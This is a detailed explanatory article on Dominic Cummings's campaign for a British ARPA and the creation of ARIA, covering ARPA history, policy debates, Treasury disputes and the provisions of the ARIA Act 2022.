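# Dominic Cummings and the creation of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency

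## The American ARPA and Cummings's case for a British one, to mid-2019

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk research in science and technology. The government announced it in February 2021 with a budget of £800 million, and it was formally established in January 2023. Its best-known advocate was Dominic Cummings, a political strategist who worked at the Department for Education in the early 2010s, ran the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership and served as chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in 2019–20. Creating such an agency was one of his conditions for becoming Johnson's adviser. His model was the American Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), specifically one office within it during the 1960s and early 1970s.

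### How the early ARPA worked

President Eisenhower set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik caught the United States by surprise. Its job was to invest in breakthrough technologies for national security. It became DARPA in 1972, when the Pentagon added "Defense" to the name. The agency had a flat structure under a single director and ran no laboratories. Its staff funded people they thought exceptionally good, mostly in universities and a few companies.

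J. C. R. Licklider headed ARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, from 1962 to 1964. He thought people were using computers very inefficiently. In Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Charles Herzfeld, who later directed ARPA, recalls lectures at ARPA in which Licklider imagined a network so seamless that users would not know which machine was solving their problem or where their data was stored. At the time, hardly anyone had a computer to themselves, let alone a connected one.

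The fullest description of the office's method comes from Alan Kay, who was a graduate student in the ARPA-funded computing group at the University of Utah and later designed some of the first software for personal computers. Kay (2004), in *The Power Of The Context*, summarised the method as "visions rather than goals" and "people, not projects". The funders' one-sentence vision was that interactive computers would become intellectual partners for everyone, on a worldwide network. Because they derived no targets from it, they could fund competing interpretations of it at the same time. They looked for researchers who would do the work whether or not anyone paid them, and then left them alone. Kay thought ordinary oversight was unnecessary and not really possible, since even true peers struggled to review the work. A lot of the work failed, and Kay compared this to the record of the baseball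 player Ty Cobb, who was one of the greats even though he failed almost two times in three.

Individuals made the appointments at ARPA. The agency's director, Jack Ruina, found Licklider, who planned to stay a year but stayed eighteen months. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland as his successor. Robert Taylor took over in 1966 and Larry Roberts in 1969.

The favourite example of how such people placed bets is the funding of the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined Cummings in Downing Street in 2020 and worked on ARIA, says that Herzfeld and Roberts talked for 20 minutes and signed off about $1 million. Cummings told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) that Taylor, not Roberts, wandered into the director's office, in "1967, or whenever it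 was". Kay's dates support Cummings's version, since Taylor was running the office then and Roberts had not yet taken over. The decision was probably less sudden than either man makes it sound. If Herzfeld had already sat through Licklider's lectures on networking, the 20 minutes came after several years of persuasion.

The other half of Cummings's model is PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, which the photocopier company Xerox opened in 1970. Taylor went there and recruited many computer scientists whom ARPA had funded. By 1973 they had completed the Alto computer. Fong's *ARPA Does Windows* traces both Apple's Macintosh and Microsoft Windows to that machine. PARC also produced the laser printer and Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers together in an office. Cummings usually writes "ARPA-PARC" as if it were one thing, but ARPA was a funding agency, while PARC was a corporate laboratory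 whose few dozen researchers built nearly all their own hardware and software.

Much of this history comes from people who were there and loved it, so it calls for some caution. Kay admits that the key principles have proved elusive, and he ranks good will among the researchers, which is hard to write into a statute, above even their brilliance. The economists and policy scholars Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe a more hands-on ARPA model, in which programme directors design programmes, then select and manage the projects. They think it suits mission-oriented research on young technologies. A government that wants to copy ARPA therefore has at least two versions to choose from, and Cummings wanted the older, looser one. He told MPs that Apollo-style missions with a goal and a deadline were a fine way to make progress, but that Licklider's project had been more powerful because it was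 vaguer.

### What Cummings wrote before he entered Downing Street

Cummings told the committee in 2021 that he had been arguing for ten years that science and technology belonged at the core of a prime minister's job. His long 2013 essay, *Some thoughts on education and political priorities*, called for an "Odyssean" education that would join mathematics and science to history and politics.

By January 2017 Cummings had turned to how governments run very large projects. In *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2*, Cummings (2017) drew lessons from the Apollo programme and its "systems management", the methods a few managers used to coordinate thousands of specialists on something nobody had built before. He argued that governments had proved these methods half a century earlier and then forgotten them. In this period he admired administrators, such as General Leslie Groves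 of the Manhattan Project and George Mueller of Apollo, at least as much as scientists.

ARPA was a case closer to ordinary science funding. In 2018 Cummings published a post on it with a 47-page paper attached. According to an early-2020 article in The Conversation, he concentrated on the years 1962 to 1975 and on Licklider's office, and drew two main lessons. One was that a few successes, worth "trillions of dollars", had paid for all the failures. The other was that Licklider had brought in great people, given them a lot of leeway, kept bureaucracy low and made sure they knew one another. The second lesson is more reliable. Cummings likes to compare a few hundred million dollars of ARPA money with the tens of trillions that computing and the internet are now worth. That value also depended on a great deal of later public and private investment, so the comparison shows that the early money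 mattered but cannot be used to predict the next agency's rate of return.

Kay, who came from the ARPA tradition himself, had been making a similar case. In *Some excerpts from recent Alan Kay emails*, Kay (2017) traced ARPA's habits back to the mobilisation of American scientists in the Second World War. He granted that other ways of getting such results might exist, but said this was the only one anybody knew of.

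In March 2019 Cummings discussed both ARPA and artificial intelligence in *On the referendum #31* (Cummings, 2019). The post began with Project Maven, a crash programme in which the Pentagon got image-recognition software to analysts of drone video in about six months. It then covered drone swarms, nuclear accidents, government procurement and the "alignment problem", the problem of guaranteeing that machines more intelligent than people serve human interests. ARPA and PARC appear in the procurement part, as another proven method that governments had ignored. Cummings asked how one would build "a Manhattan Project for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board), and thought systems management was relevant to the answer. But he did not propose a British ARPA as a way to make AI safe. He wanted a new institution with global reach to deal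 with the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, because he considered the United Nations "worse than useless" for this. The same theory of management informed his case for ARPA and his thinking about AI safety, but ARIA did not start as an AI safety scheme.

Cummings later edited one of his posts from that month to add a reference to a SARS coronavirus (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2020), so the live blog is an imperfect record of what he thought at the time.

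Cummings published another post on 11 March 2019. Its title gives its two main claims, that small teams are more disruptive and that science is becoming far less efficient. In it he insisted that "we KNOW" how effective the computing funding of the 1960s and 1970s had been. In late June, a month before he went to work in Downing Street, he published his long post on high-performance government. It compared the ordinary Cabinet room with what he called "Seeing Rooms", control centres where ministers could examine live data and test arguments against evidence. He borrowed from the physicist Michael Nielsen and the designer Bret Victor, who both work on tools for thinking, and returned to PARC, from which, he said, Bill Gates and Steve Jobs had more or less stolen their ideas. He later summarised the post as a warning that the Cabinet room would collapse in a serious crisis.

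Cummings told MPs that the agency was "not in any way my idea" and that he had only repeated what leading scientists and technologists had been suggesting for decades. Phillips says the same, and adds that several teams in government had tried before. He says the later group differed because its members had studied the subject for years and knew some of the ARPA veterans personally. Kay had got in touch by commenting on an article that Phillips co-wrote in 2018.

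### His diagnosis of research funding

Cummings complains that research funders are all alike. He made this argument most fully to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2021, when he held up a chart by Nielsen that showed the world's funders in one small bubble inside a much larger space of possible ways to support science.

In Cummings's account, the similarity between funders makes it hard for unusual people and projects to get money. Funders judge researchers by papers, preferably in journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, and peer-review committees decide who gets grants. Because these committees have to reach consensus, they tend to choose cautious, incremental proposals from applicants with a record. Applicants spend much of their time on forms, some of which ask them to predict the effects of work they have yet to do. A team that wants to build software or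 a tool has no paper to offer, and a 21-year-old with a strange idea has no record. Neither can try a different sort of funder, because the others use the same criteria. Cummings therefore thought that extra money does little by itself. He told MPs that the US National Institutes of Health had doubled its budget without changing how it spent the money, and claimed, without offering evidence, that the doubling had had no impact.

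His examples are vivid and mostly anecdotal. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, asked his old funders whether they would support his early idea today, and they said there was no way. Applicants in pure mathematics had to fill in an impact assessment, which Alan Turing could hardly have completed in 1936 for the paper that led to digital computers. Cummings says it took him 18 months in government to get rid of the form, and that it returned twice after officials had deleted it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind, had to go to California for money. This last example doesn't fit Cummings's case well, because private investors did what he wanted a public agency to do.

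Britain is usually credited with 13% of the most-cited 1% of papers in the world, but when Phillips and colleagues looked only at the hundred most-cited papers over ten years, the British share fell to between 3% and 5%. Phillips takes this as a sign of a system set up to produce many good papers and few great ones, though he concedes that the measure has "all sorts of problems". The figures fit the diagnosis but do not show that committees and forms are the cause, and Phillips thinks the problem exists around the world.

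### Kealey's objection

The most direct attack on Cummings's history of ARPA came from Terence Kealey, a biochemist and former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham who opposes state funding of science in general. In *The problem with the Tory obsession with DARPA*, an article of February 2020, Kealey accepted that Silicon Valley owed a debt to ARPA but argued that America got its computer industry because Congress cut the agency. Senator Mike Mansfield had pushed through legislation that confined ARPA to defence work, and researchers who lost their funding moved to PARC, a private laboratory, where they invented the personal computer. Kealey's broader argument was that state funding crowds out private research, because there are only so many good researchers and each one the state takes on is one fewer for the market.

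In *No to ARPA*, a longer paper of 2020 for the Adam Smith Institute, Kealey mentions amendments of 1969–70 and 1973 and attributes the move of people to PARC to the second. But Xerox had opened PARC in 1970, and the Alto was complete by 1973. The earlier amendment fits these dates better, and it may well have made hiring easier for Xerox. Even Charlie Gere, the historian Kealey quotes on this, attributes the migration both to the amendment and to Taylor's presence at PARC.

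A larger difficulty is that ARPA had spent a decade paying to train the generation of computer scientists that Congress then released into industry. Kay says that his ideas led to nothing very interesting until he encountered "The ARPA Dream" at Utah. The PARC story also leaves out the internet. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, traces the internet from the ARPANET through later networks managed by another federal body, the National Science Foundation.

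On crowding out, the same history says the government provided roughly three-quarters of the funding in the early computer field. Kealey could answer that this only shows how much of the field the state had taken over, and a funding share does not show what companies would have done if left alone. Still, it is hard to identify the thriving private research that ARPA was supposedly crowding out. Kealey also cites Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study of some 700 research "events" behind twenty weapons systems. Only two of the events counted as pure science, which is fair evidence against the idea that pure science feeds weapons development. But the study has little bearing on Licklider's office, whose researchers were building working computer systems that nobody had ordered as weapons.

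Cummings and Kealey both think that the agency changed sharply in the early to mid-1970s, but they disagree about whether America lost anything by it. Cummings dates the change to 1975 and told MPs that the agency became more bureaucratic, so that its staff had to invent official reasons for funding things like the internet. His evidence is what ARPA veterans told him. This account is a little at odds with his own *On the referendum #31*, where he credits the DARPA of the 1970s with sparking stealth aircraft, GPS and precision weapons. The later agency plainly went on producing important technology, but if the veterans are right, it had lost the freedom to back an open-ended idea without a military excuse.

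Cummings also does not think private ownership saved PARC. He says Xerox could not overcome its internal incentives, let Jobs and Gates develop PARC's ideas, fired Taylor and broke up the best team in the history of computing research.

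## Getting the agency into government plans, July 2019 to March 2021

On Sunday 21 July 2019, three days before he became prime minister, Boris Johnson went to Cummings's house and asked him to come to Downing Street to help with Brexit. The date comes from the New Statesman, and the other details from Cummings, who described the conversation to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2021. Cummings said Johnson agreed to his four conditions: being "deadly serious" about getting Brexit done without a second referendum, doubling the science budget, creating "some ARPA-like entity", and supporting Cummings in changing how Whitehall and the Cabinet Office worked.

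Nobody else was in the living room. Phillips also mentions four demands in his Statecraft interview, but he joined the government nine months later, so he is not an independent witness. Better evidence is that the government included the agency in its published plans within three months, after earlier teams had tried and failed to set up a British ARPA.

### From the Queen's Speech to the Budget

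The first public commitment came on 14 October 2019 in the Queen's Speech, which set out the government's programme for the new session of Parliament. Its only mention of the agency was the phrase "the development of a new funding agency". In the accompanying briefing, the UK government's *Queen's Speech Lobby Pack 2019*, ministers promised a new way to fund emerging fields, "broadly modelled" on ARPA, and said they would finalise the proposal with industry and academics. Unlike many other measures in the pack, the agency had no named bill, which mattered a year later when the Treasury questioned whether it needed one.

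People who followed science policy saw Cummings's influence in it at once. James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy, asked in a tweet that Chemistry World reproduced, "Are we now redesigning UK research system based on Dom C's blog?" He also pointed out that UKRI, the product of the last big reorganisation, was only 18 months old.

The government had no majority, so little could happen before an election. In a campaign speech on 13 November, Johnson promised to raise public spending on research and development to £18 billion a year by 2024–25. The £800 million for the agency originated in the press notice that the Conservatives issued with the speech. James Tooze of the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a research-funding lobby group, discussed the notice the next day in *First indication of Conservative priorities for science and engineering* (2019). He wrote that the party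 planned to spend the money over five years, some of it on "blue skies" research with no immediate use in view. The science minister, Chris Skidmore, gave the same figure on Twitter. He also said that the agency would sit outside UKRI, according to Times Higher Education's *Tory spending plans include £800 million budget for ‘UK Darpa’* (2019). How the party arrived at £800 million is unclear.

The Conservative Party published its manifesto later in November, promising part of its extra research money to an arm's-length body that would fund "high-risk, high-payoff research". It didn't say how much. Phillips remembers the commitment as £800 million for a "high-risk, high-reward" research agency, and says that this was essentially the text "word for word". The £800 million in the manifesto is for capturing and storing carbon emissions, and Phillips has probably confused the manifesto with the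 press notice. The mistake matters little to his account, because "high-risk" was in the text, and he and his colleagues relied on that part.

The actual wording is also better evidence of Cummings's influence than the wording Phillips remembers. In a June 2017 blog post, Cummings described ARPA's job as funding "high risk/high payoff technology development", a line quoted in ConservativeHome's *Snap guide to this session's government legislation* (2021). The October briefing on the agency did not include the phrase, but ministers used it after the manifesto, in their notes for a second Queen's Speech on 19 December, according to *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (Waitzman, 2021), a briefing for the House of Lords. Admirers of ARPA often use the phrase, so this is only a clue to his influence. But Cummings certainly worked on the manifesto's science policy. He told MPs that he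 had tried to include a guarantee that Brexit would not cost British science any money, though he could not remember whether it had survived.

Cummings did not get everything he wanted into the manifesto. CaSE (2019) found that the £18 billion was missing and that the party's costings took public research spending to only just over £14 billion in 2023–24. Stian Westlake, who had advised three Conservative science ministers, said in Times Higher Education's *Tory election victory sets scene for UK research funding battle* that some of the science pledges were other people's ideas, but agreed that the ARPA pledge was one of Cummings's causes.

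The money became government policy in the Budget of 11 March 2020. Rishi Sunak, the new chancellor, committed "at least" £800 million to the agency and raised the target for all public research spending to £22 billion a year by 2024–25. Civil Service World's *Sunak confirms £800m for "blue skies" research agency amid R&D funding boost* describes the agency's money as part of that increase. This fits what Cummings told a committee of MPs, that the £800 million was always meant to be additional and that he had promised this to the Royal Society and the existing funders. The promise looked less secure in March 2021, when Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, still could not tell the same committee what UKRI's budget would be for the financial year starting in two weeks.

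### The people who did the work

Cummings says he made some progress in the second half of 2019, until Brexit took up everyone's time. After the election, he says, science funding was the main thing he worked on in January. That month he published a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits" to apply for jobs in Downing Street, which is how Phillips got a job there.

Phillips had finished his PhD a few months earlier and had never worked in politics. He already knew Cummings a little through a network of people who studied the early ARPA and Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. He started on 15 April 2020, during the first lockdown, as both science adviser in the prime minister's Policy Unit and special adviser to the business secretary, whose department would be responsible for the agency. The joint post was useful because the project needed both offices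 to agree.

According to Phillips, the planning meetings took place twice a week in the Cabinet Room. Cummings attended, along with Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser; the head of UKRI; and a few people from the science and technology group across Whitehall. Officials of various ranks also came, including a junior one, Zak Lawton, whom Phillips calls brilliant. The group went through the legal arrangements of other agencies and picked out rules to remove or add. Cummings supported this general picture when he told MPs about "dozens and dozens of meetings" on the subject, but the details of who attended and how often they met come only from Phillips.

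The plan was to keep the new agency out of UKRI's hands, so UKRI's presence is a little surprising. But according to Cummings, Ottoline Leyser, who took over UKRI in summer 2020, agreed with the plan. She later publicly welcomed the agency as a way of "extending the reach of the current system", which is at least compatible with his account.

The group relied mainly on the manifesto to answer objections. Whenever someone in a meeting complained that the plan was very risky, Phillips and his colleagues replied that the manifesto had promised high-risk research, and they could add that the country had voted for it. British civil servants treat a winning party's manifesto as an instruction, so it mattered little inside Whitehall that very few people can have voted Conservative because of one sentence about a research agency. Anyone who made the usual objection, that the agency might waste public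 money on failures, was now disagreeing with government policy.

### Covid as delay and as argument

The pandemic interrupted the work for several months, but it also gave Cummings and Phillips a new argument for the agency. Cummings told MPs that between February and April 2020 nobody in the British state, including the prime minister, could make rapid decisions on science funding.

Phillips gives a more detailed example. Official policy required every Covid test to be at least as sensitive as a laboratory PCR test, which officials put at 99%. Before starting the job, Phillips spent about ten days phoning scientists to look for things the government had missed. Some told him that speed and scale mattered as much as sensitivity, since testing everybody with a 50% sensitive test would do far more good than testing one person with a 99% sensitive one. He says it took until July to get this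 accepted, after he wrote a 20-page paper on a Sunday afternoon and Cummings called a meeting where Vallance and others agreed with it.

The group then checked its design for the agency against such episodes, asking whether ARIA would be able to buy these tests, assemble the right experts and run a quick trial. If a rule would have stopped it, that was a reason to exempt the agency from the rule.

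This is a sensible way to find out which rules cause delay, but it supports a permanent new agency less directly than Cummings suggested. His favourite success of 2020 was the Vaccine Taskforce, which Vallance proposed and Downing Street took out of the Department of Health's control. It moved fast because the prime minister had personally authorised it, and it didn't need an act of Parliament. An agency like ARIA is more useful when there is no emergency and no prime minister removing obstacles. Some MPs took the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party thought the past year had shown the need for checks on public money, and asked how "extreme freedom" would avoid "extreme cronyism".

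### The Treasury and the bill

By Cummings's account, Treasury officials said in September or October 2020 that they had their own legal advice and the agency did not need a bill after all. They feared that if Parliament exempted one body from the Treasury's rules, every other body would ask for the same freedom.

Cummings presented this as an example of how hard it is for Whitehall to create anything with little bureaucracy. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked why anyone was still debating legislation a year after the Queen's Speech. But ministers had promised only an agency in that speech, not legislation, so the Treasury was not breaking a published commitment. Its worry was also reasonable for a finance ministry. An act would make the agency's exemptions harder for a later government to remove, which was presumably why Cummings wanted one and the Treasury didn't.

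This account is Cummings's own and does not include the side of the Treasury officials he was arguing with. It has some indirect support. Waitzman records that on 12 February 2021 the committee was still asking the government whether primary legislation would be needed, so the question was still publicly unresolved months after the quarrel Cummings describes. Cummings was careful not to blame the whole department. He called Sunak a consistent supporter of research spending and praised the Treasury's chief scientific adviser, Phil Duffy, for fighting bureaucracy.

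Cummings had a second quarrel with the Treasury, over pure mathematics. Besides the impact forms, which he says took him 18 months to abolish, Treasury officials wanted a business case for how the subject should be funded. He says that people across the system emailed each other about it for eight months, until he got the officials into a room and asked what everyone was doing. By his account, they were "sheepish" and dropped it. The 18 months he gives for the forms is longer than his time as chief adviser, which a UK Parliament transcript dates from July 2019 to November 2020, about 16 months. Either he rounded up or the forms were abolished after he left. He told MPs that in 2020 he had spent far more time on this sort of general problem than on the new agency.

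### The announcement and the bill, without Cummings

Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020. The New Statesman described his exit as the end of a failed coup. Cummings says he had told Johnson in July that he would leave by 18 December at the latest. By the time he left, the agency had a budget but no public name, staff or legislation establishing it.

Kwarteng became business secretary in January 2021 and announced the Advanced Research and Invention Agency on 19 February, a week after the committee had complained that its purpose was unclear. In the press release, UK government's *UK to launch new research agency* (2021), he promised to strip out "unnecessary red tape" and to have the agency fully operational by 2022. The release included supportive quotes from Vallance and Leyser. It did not mention Cummings, but newspapers did, as in Stone's *‘Cummings pet project’ research agency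 to go ahead, government confirms*. The budget was still £800 million, now over four years. BBC's *UK to launch 'high risk' science agency* put the government's allocation to its research programmes and bodies at £10.36 billion for 2020–21, so ARIA's average annual budget would be roughly 2% of that amount.

Kwarteng's department introduced the bill on 2 March. ConservativeHome called it the "Dominic Cummings Memorial Bill".

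### How much of it was Cummings's doing

The nickname is fair as far as timing goes, because the agency would probably not have appeared in the Queen's Speech of October 2019 without Cummings. The idea had been around for decades, as both he and Phillips insist, but no one had been able to make a prime minister agree to it. In July 2019 Johnson badly needed Cummings, who used this to get a commitment that no scientist or official could have extracted. Cummings then recruited Phillips and had the standing to bring senior people into the Cabinet Room twice a week.

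Cummings played a smaller part in what happened afterwards. Sunak put the money in the Budget. Vallance and Leyser gave the plan a scientific respectability that Cummings, by then a very divisive figure, could not, and he said that many officials had "worked extremely hard" on it. The best evidence that others wanted the agency is that it survived his departure. Ministers could easily have dropped an unfinished scheme so closely associated with him, especially when public finances were under such strain, but they introduced a bill within four months of his leaving.

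The government did not necessarily want ARIA for Cummings's reasons. Kwarteng appeared before the committee straight after Cummings on 17 March, and Clark asked him whether he recognised Cummings's description of a research system buried in bureaucracy. "Dominic has his own particular take on things," Kwarteng replied. He thought UKRI worked well, and he wanted ARIA because leading researchers had told him that a country needs several kinds of funder.

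## How the agency's independence was to be protected: Cummings's proposals and the ARIA Act 2022

Cummings appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 17 March 2021, two weeks after the bill to create ARIA was introduced and four months after he left government. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP who thought bureaucrats had got their "grubby mitts" on the bill, asked whether he was pleased with it. "There are too many restrictions," Cummings replied, and he described the agency he would have set up instead.

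### The design Cummings described

Cummings wanted a director and no more than four trustees to have real control of the agency. He thought nobody took serious responsibility on the usual government boards of about 20 people. He also wanted ministers and committees kept out of decisions about how the agency spent its money. If a director found someone like Licklider with a ten-year vision, he thought the agency should be able to give that person £50 million a year for the decade. That would total £500 million, while the agency's entire initial budget was £800 million.

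To work this way, ARIA had to be exempt from the rules on procurement (how public bodies buy things), state aid (subsidies to companies), human resources and civil service pay, and from the Treasury's business cases. Cummings accepted that business cases made some sense elsewhere in government, but said they did a lot of damage in science.

He justified all this with Nielsen's chart of possible funding methods, on which the existing funders share one small red circle. ARIA's purpose was to try methods outside the circle. He also used the chart to answer worries about money. Britain could not match Chinese and American spending, he argued, but nearly all of it was inside the circle too, so a country that did things differently could get dramatic results with less.

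The chart illustrates an opportunity, but it can't show that the untried methods would work. Some may be untried because they obviously wouldn't. For evidence that the methods work, Cummings relied on ARPA, PARC and a few other famous successes, such as the early Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. He had no count of loosely run funders that produced nothing.

Cummings kept his mission statement for ARIA deliberately vague. The agency was to speed up scientific discovery "far beyond what is currently normal" and seek strategic advantage for Britain in some fields. He did not want it to focus on defence or on "buzzwords" like AI, quantum and net zero. The staff would need time to find problems worth working on, often by talking to odd people whom nobody else was funding. They should not build their own laboratories, because ARPA had avoided empire-building by funding other people's.

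Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP who broadly liked the idea, asked how many projects out of 100 ought to succeed. Cummings borrowed Kay's baseball comparison and said perhaps a third, though probably fewer. He argued that if nothing failed, the agency was not taking enough risks. This is reasonable, but a badly run agency would also have many failures, so the failure rate alone is weak evidence of how well ARIA is doing.

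Cummings was less worried that the government would abandon ARIA than that it would "half" create it and end up with another ordinary funder. He told MPs that in that case the government would do better not to bother, and he felt the same about putting ARIA inside UKRI. Leyser, UKRI's head, gave the committee a slightly more qualified view. According to Research Professional News' *UK Research and Innovation chiefs say new agency must work*, she said the agency could operate effectively within UKRI only if it had much more autonomy than UKRI itself. Their positions differ little in practice, since UKRI could hardly grant freedom it didn't have. But Cummings's "all or nothing" view seems too strong, because an agency that could buy equipment quickly and back strange people would be useful even if a minister had to approve its salaries.

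The design depended on finding the right five people. Fletcher asked how such a small group would avoid being fooled by the "tinfoil hat brigade". Cummings said there was no alternative to choosing people with good taste in ideas and researchers. ARPA veterans had told him that great funders seemed to be rarer than Nobel prizewinners, and he thought a poor choice of leader was the most obvious way for ARIA to fail. He named Nielsen, the physicist Steve Hsu and the mathematician Tim Gowers as the sort of people he had in mind, and said he would turn down any role himself. He did not explain who would appoint the trustees, or who could remove them if their taste turned out to be bad.

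### The empty business case

In his Statecraft interview, Phillips describes how the planning group tried to put this into practice. A normal business case sets out in minute detail, years ahead, what a new body will do. For ARIA, the group left out how many programmes it would run, how many programme directors it would hire, and how it would recruit or buy things. They wanted to find exceptional leaders first and let them decide. Phillips calls this an "empty business case". He says the chair and board, rather than Whitehall officials, are primarily responsible for managing the money, though he admits this simplifies slightly.

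Phillips recalls meetings in which everyone agreed that a value-for-money rule would make an investment worse value for money. They were told to keep the rule anyway, so that anyone called before a select committee could show they had followed the process. He also points out that researchers who must explain their plans years in advance can't easily change course when they learn something.

But an empty business case leaves an evaluator with no promises to check. Phillips proposes that people such as former DARPA directors and leading technologists review ARIA after ten years and judge whether it hired good people and let them take risks. That is probably the right way to assess such an agency, but it means relying on expert taste a second time.

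### What Parliament passed

The bill left the Commons unamended in June 2021, as Waitzman records, and received royal assent on 24 February 2022. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA may carry out research or pay others to do it, in any science, including the social sciences, and in any country. It can fund research through grants, loans, prizes and investments in companies. Its duty to consider the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life rules out very little.

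Section 3 allows ARIA to give "particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. This is only a permission, so a cautious board could lawfully ignore it. The section still gives ARIA's leaders useful protection when a project fails and MPs ask why ARIA funded it.

ARIA's board is bigger than Cummings wanted. It must include at least four executives, and the non-executives must outnumber them, so it has at least nine members. However, the board can delegate any of its functions to a single member of staff, so individuals can still choose risky projects to fund.

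The secretary of state appoints the first chief executive, the chair and all the other non-executives except the government's chief scientific adviser, who has a seat automatically. After that, the chair appoints the executives. A minister can block or remove an executive only for reasons of national security, but can remove any non-executive except the chief scientific adviser on whatever grounds he or she "considers appropriate". A minister who disliked ARIA's choices could not sack the chief executive, but could replace the chair and most of the board. Stringer therefore had a point when he complained that the government could take control of the agency, although doing so would take time and be hard to hide.

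The minister can also give ARIA orders on national security grounds. According to Waitzman, the department argued that the minister might have to give such orders "urgently and privately", and that it would not be appropriate to involve Parliament.

ARIA got its exemption from public procurement rules and kept it when Parliament later replaced those rules. The Act does not exempt ARIA from the subsidy rules that replaced EU state aid law after Brexit. ARIA is not part of the Crown, so its employees are not on civil service pay scales, but it needs the secretary of state's consent for what it pays them.

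Cummings wanted a law despite the Treasury's resistance, and he got one, but the Act doesn't mention business cases. The empty business case, one of the freedoms he and Phillips cared about most, therefore depends on the terms of ARIA's grant. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) give an example of the usual terms, a requirement to follow the principles of *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook on spending. A later government could tighten ARIA's terms without going back to Parliament.

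No government can use the Act to dissolve ARIA until February 2032. From then on, a minister must consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses before dissolving it, so Phillips slightly understates the difficulty in saying that a minister can just sign a piece of paper. But the minister has no duty to fund ARIA, so an unfriendly government could cut off its money well before 2032.

| | Cummings's proposal | The Act |
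|---|---|---|
| Board | A director and up to four trustees | At least nine members, mostly non-executives |
| Ministers | No part in spending decisions | Can set grant conditions and give national security orders |
| UKRI | Complete separation | A separate body |
| Mission | Broad and vague | No set mission; must consider benefit to the UK |
| Failure | Most projects fail | May favour research with a high risk of failure |
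| Procurement | Exempt | Exempt |
| State aid | Exempt | No exemption |
| Pay | Free of civil service scales | Needs ministerial consent |
| Business case | None | No provision |
| Laboratories | None of its own | Allowed |

Cummings's complaint about restrictions is fair on pay and the board, but the Act is closer to what he wanted on the choice of research. George Freeman, a business minister, told MPs that ARIA's structure was designed to avoid "meddling Ministers", in an exchange Redwood published in *My intervention in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill debate*. Outside national security, the Act gives ministers no express power to tell ARIA what to fund. Kwarteng had seemed to want slightly more influence. After his appearance on 17 March, Wonkhe's *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding* reported that his department would set "tramlines" for the agency, based on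 the government's existing "grand challenges", but the Act does not include any.

Peers backed a large restriction on ARIA, an amendment meant to ensure that it took a stake in any business or project it funded. For ten years, companies would also have needed ARIA's approval for a foreign takeover or to transfer intellectual property abroad. MPs removed the amendment by 304 votes to 208, according to City A.M.'s *Equity interest requirement removed from new £800m taxpayer-funded research agency*. The peers were worried that Britain would pay for inventions that other countries would exploit. That is a real problem, but a compulsory stake would have put off some of the people ARIA most wanted to fund.

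### The argument over a mission

A month before Cummings gave evidence, the committee had published a report on the agency. It saw a role for a new funder but called the government's plan "a brand in search of a product". Dunton (2021) reported in *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’* that the MPs wanted the agency to serve a client, probably a government department, as DARPA serves the Pentagon. They suggested health, business or defence. They thought the budget was enough for two missions at most, and said that ministers should choose these before anyone appointed a director. Phillips and his colleagues had the reverse order in mind.

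The committee agreed with Cummings on many other points. It wanted little bureaucracy, freedom from normal pay limits and funding that allowed 10 to 15 years for results. It also thought the agency should be able to do contentious things without asking a minister each time.

The government replied in April that ARIA would have an "open mission" and could work with several departments. Research Professional News reported in *But science minister concedes it is vital Aria has clear research focus* that the science minister, Amanda Solloway, conceded that each programme needed a clear focus. Tooze, in *Policy Officer James Tooze reflects on Dominic Cummings’ appearance*, called the bill "relatively threadbare" and complained that it did nothing to clarify the mission. When the bill returned to the Commons in June, MPs debated a clause that would have made health research ARIA's primary mission.

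Phillips has a good answer to those, including Labour, who wanted ARIA to be given a mission. If ministers already knew what the mission should be, they could give it to UKRI. Nobody setting targets for ARPA after Sputnik would have told it to create the personal computer industry. Phillips wanted ARIA to look for things the government did not know to ask for.

This is less convincing as an answer to the demand that ARIA have a client. Licklider's office had the Pentagon behind it, with a huge budget and a lasting reason to pay for new technology, even though nobody there ordered a personal computer from it. ARIA's sponsor department has no comparable need for what ARIA invents. Cummings rejected the Department of Health as a client because he wanted ARIA to range across all of science, and because he thought the department had been a "total disaster" at buying things in 2020. A client would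 have narrowed ARIA's research, but it might also have given the agency a first customer and a defender in the cabinet.

### Cronyism and the Manhattan Project

Carol Monaghan worried about cronyism, a natural concern about an agency in which five people hand out money according to taste. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, observed that Cummings had suggested candidates he knew. Cummings told Monaghan that she had the problem the wrong way round. He said that existing systems already reward high-status, well-connected people, and that the heavy procurement rules the Pentagon introduced in the 1960s had produced corruption in the defence industry.

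Cummings's main evidence was the Manhattan Project. General Groves, he said, went around the country handing out about 2% of American GDP, often on a handshake and with "absolutely no lawyers involved". When Congress examined the accounts after the war, it was astonished to find no corruption.

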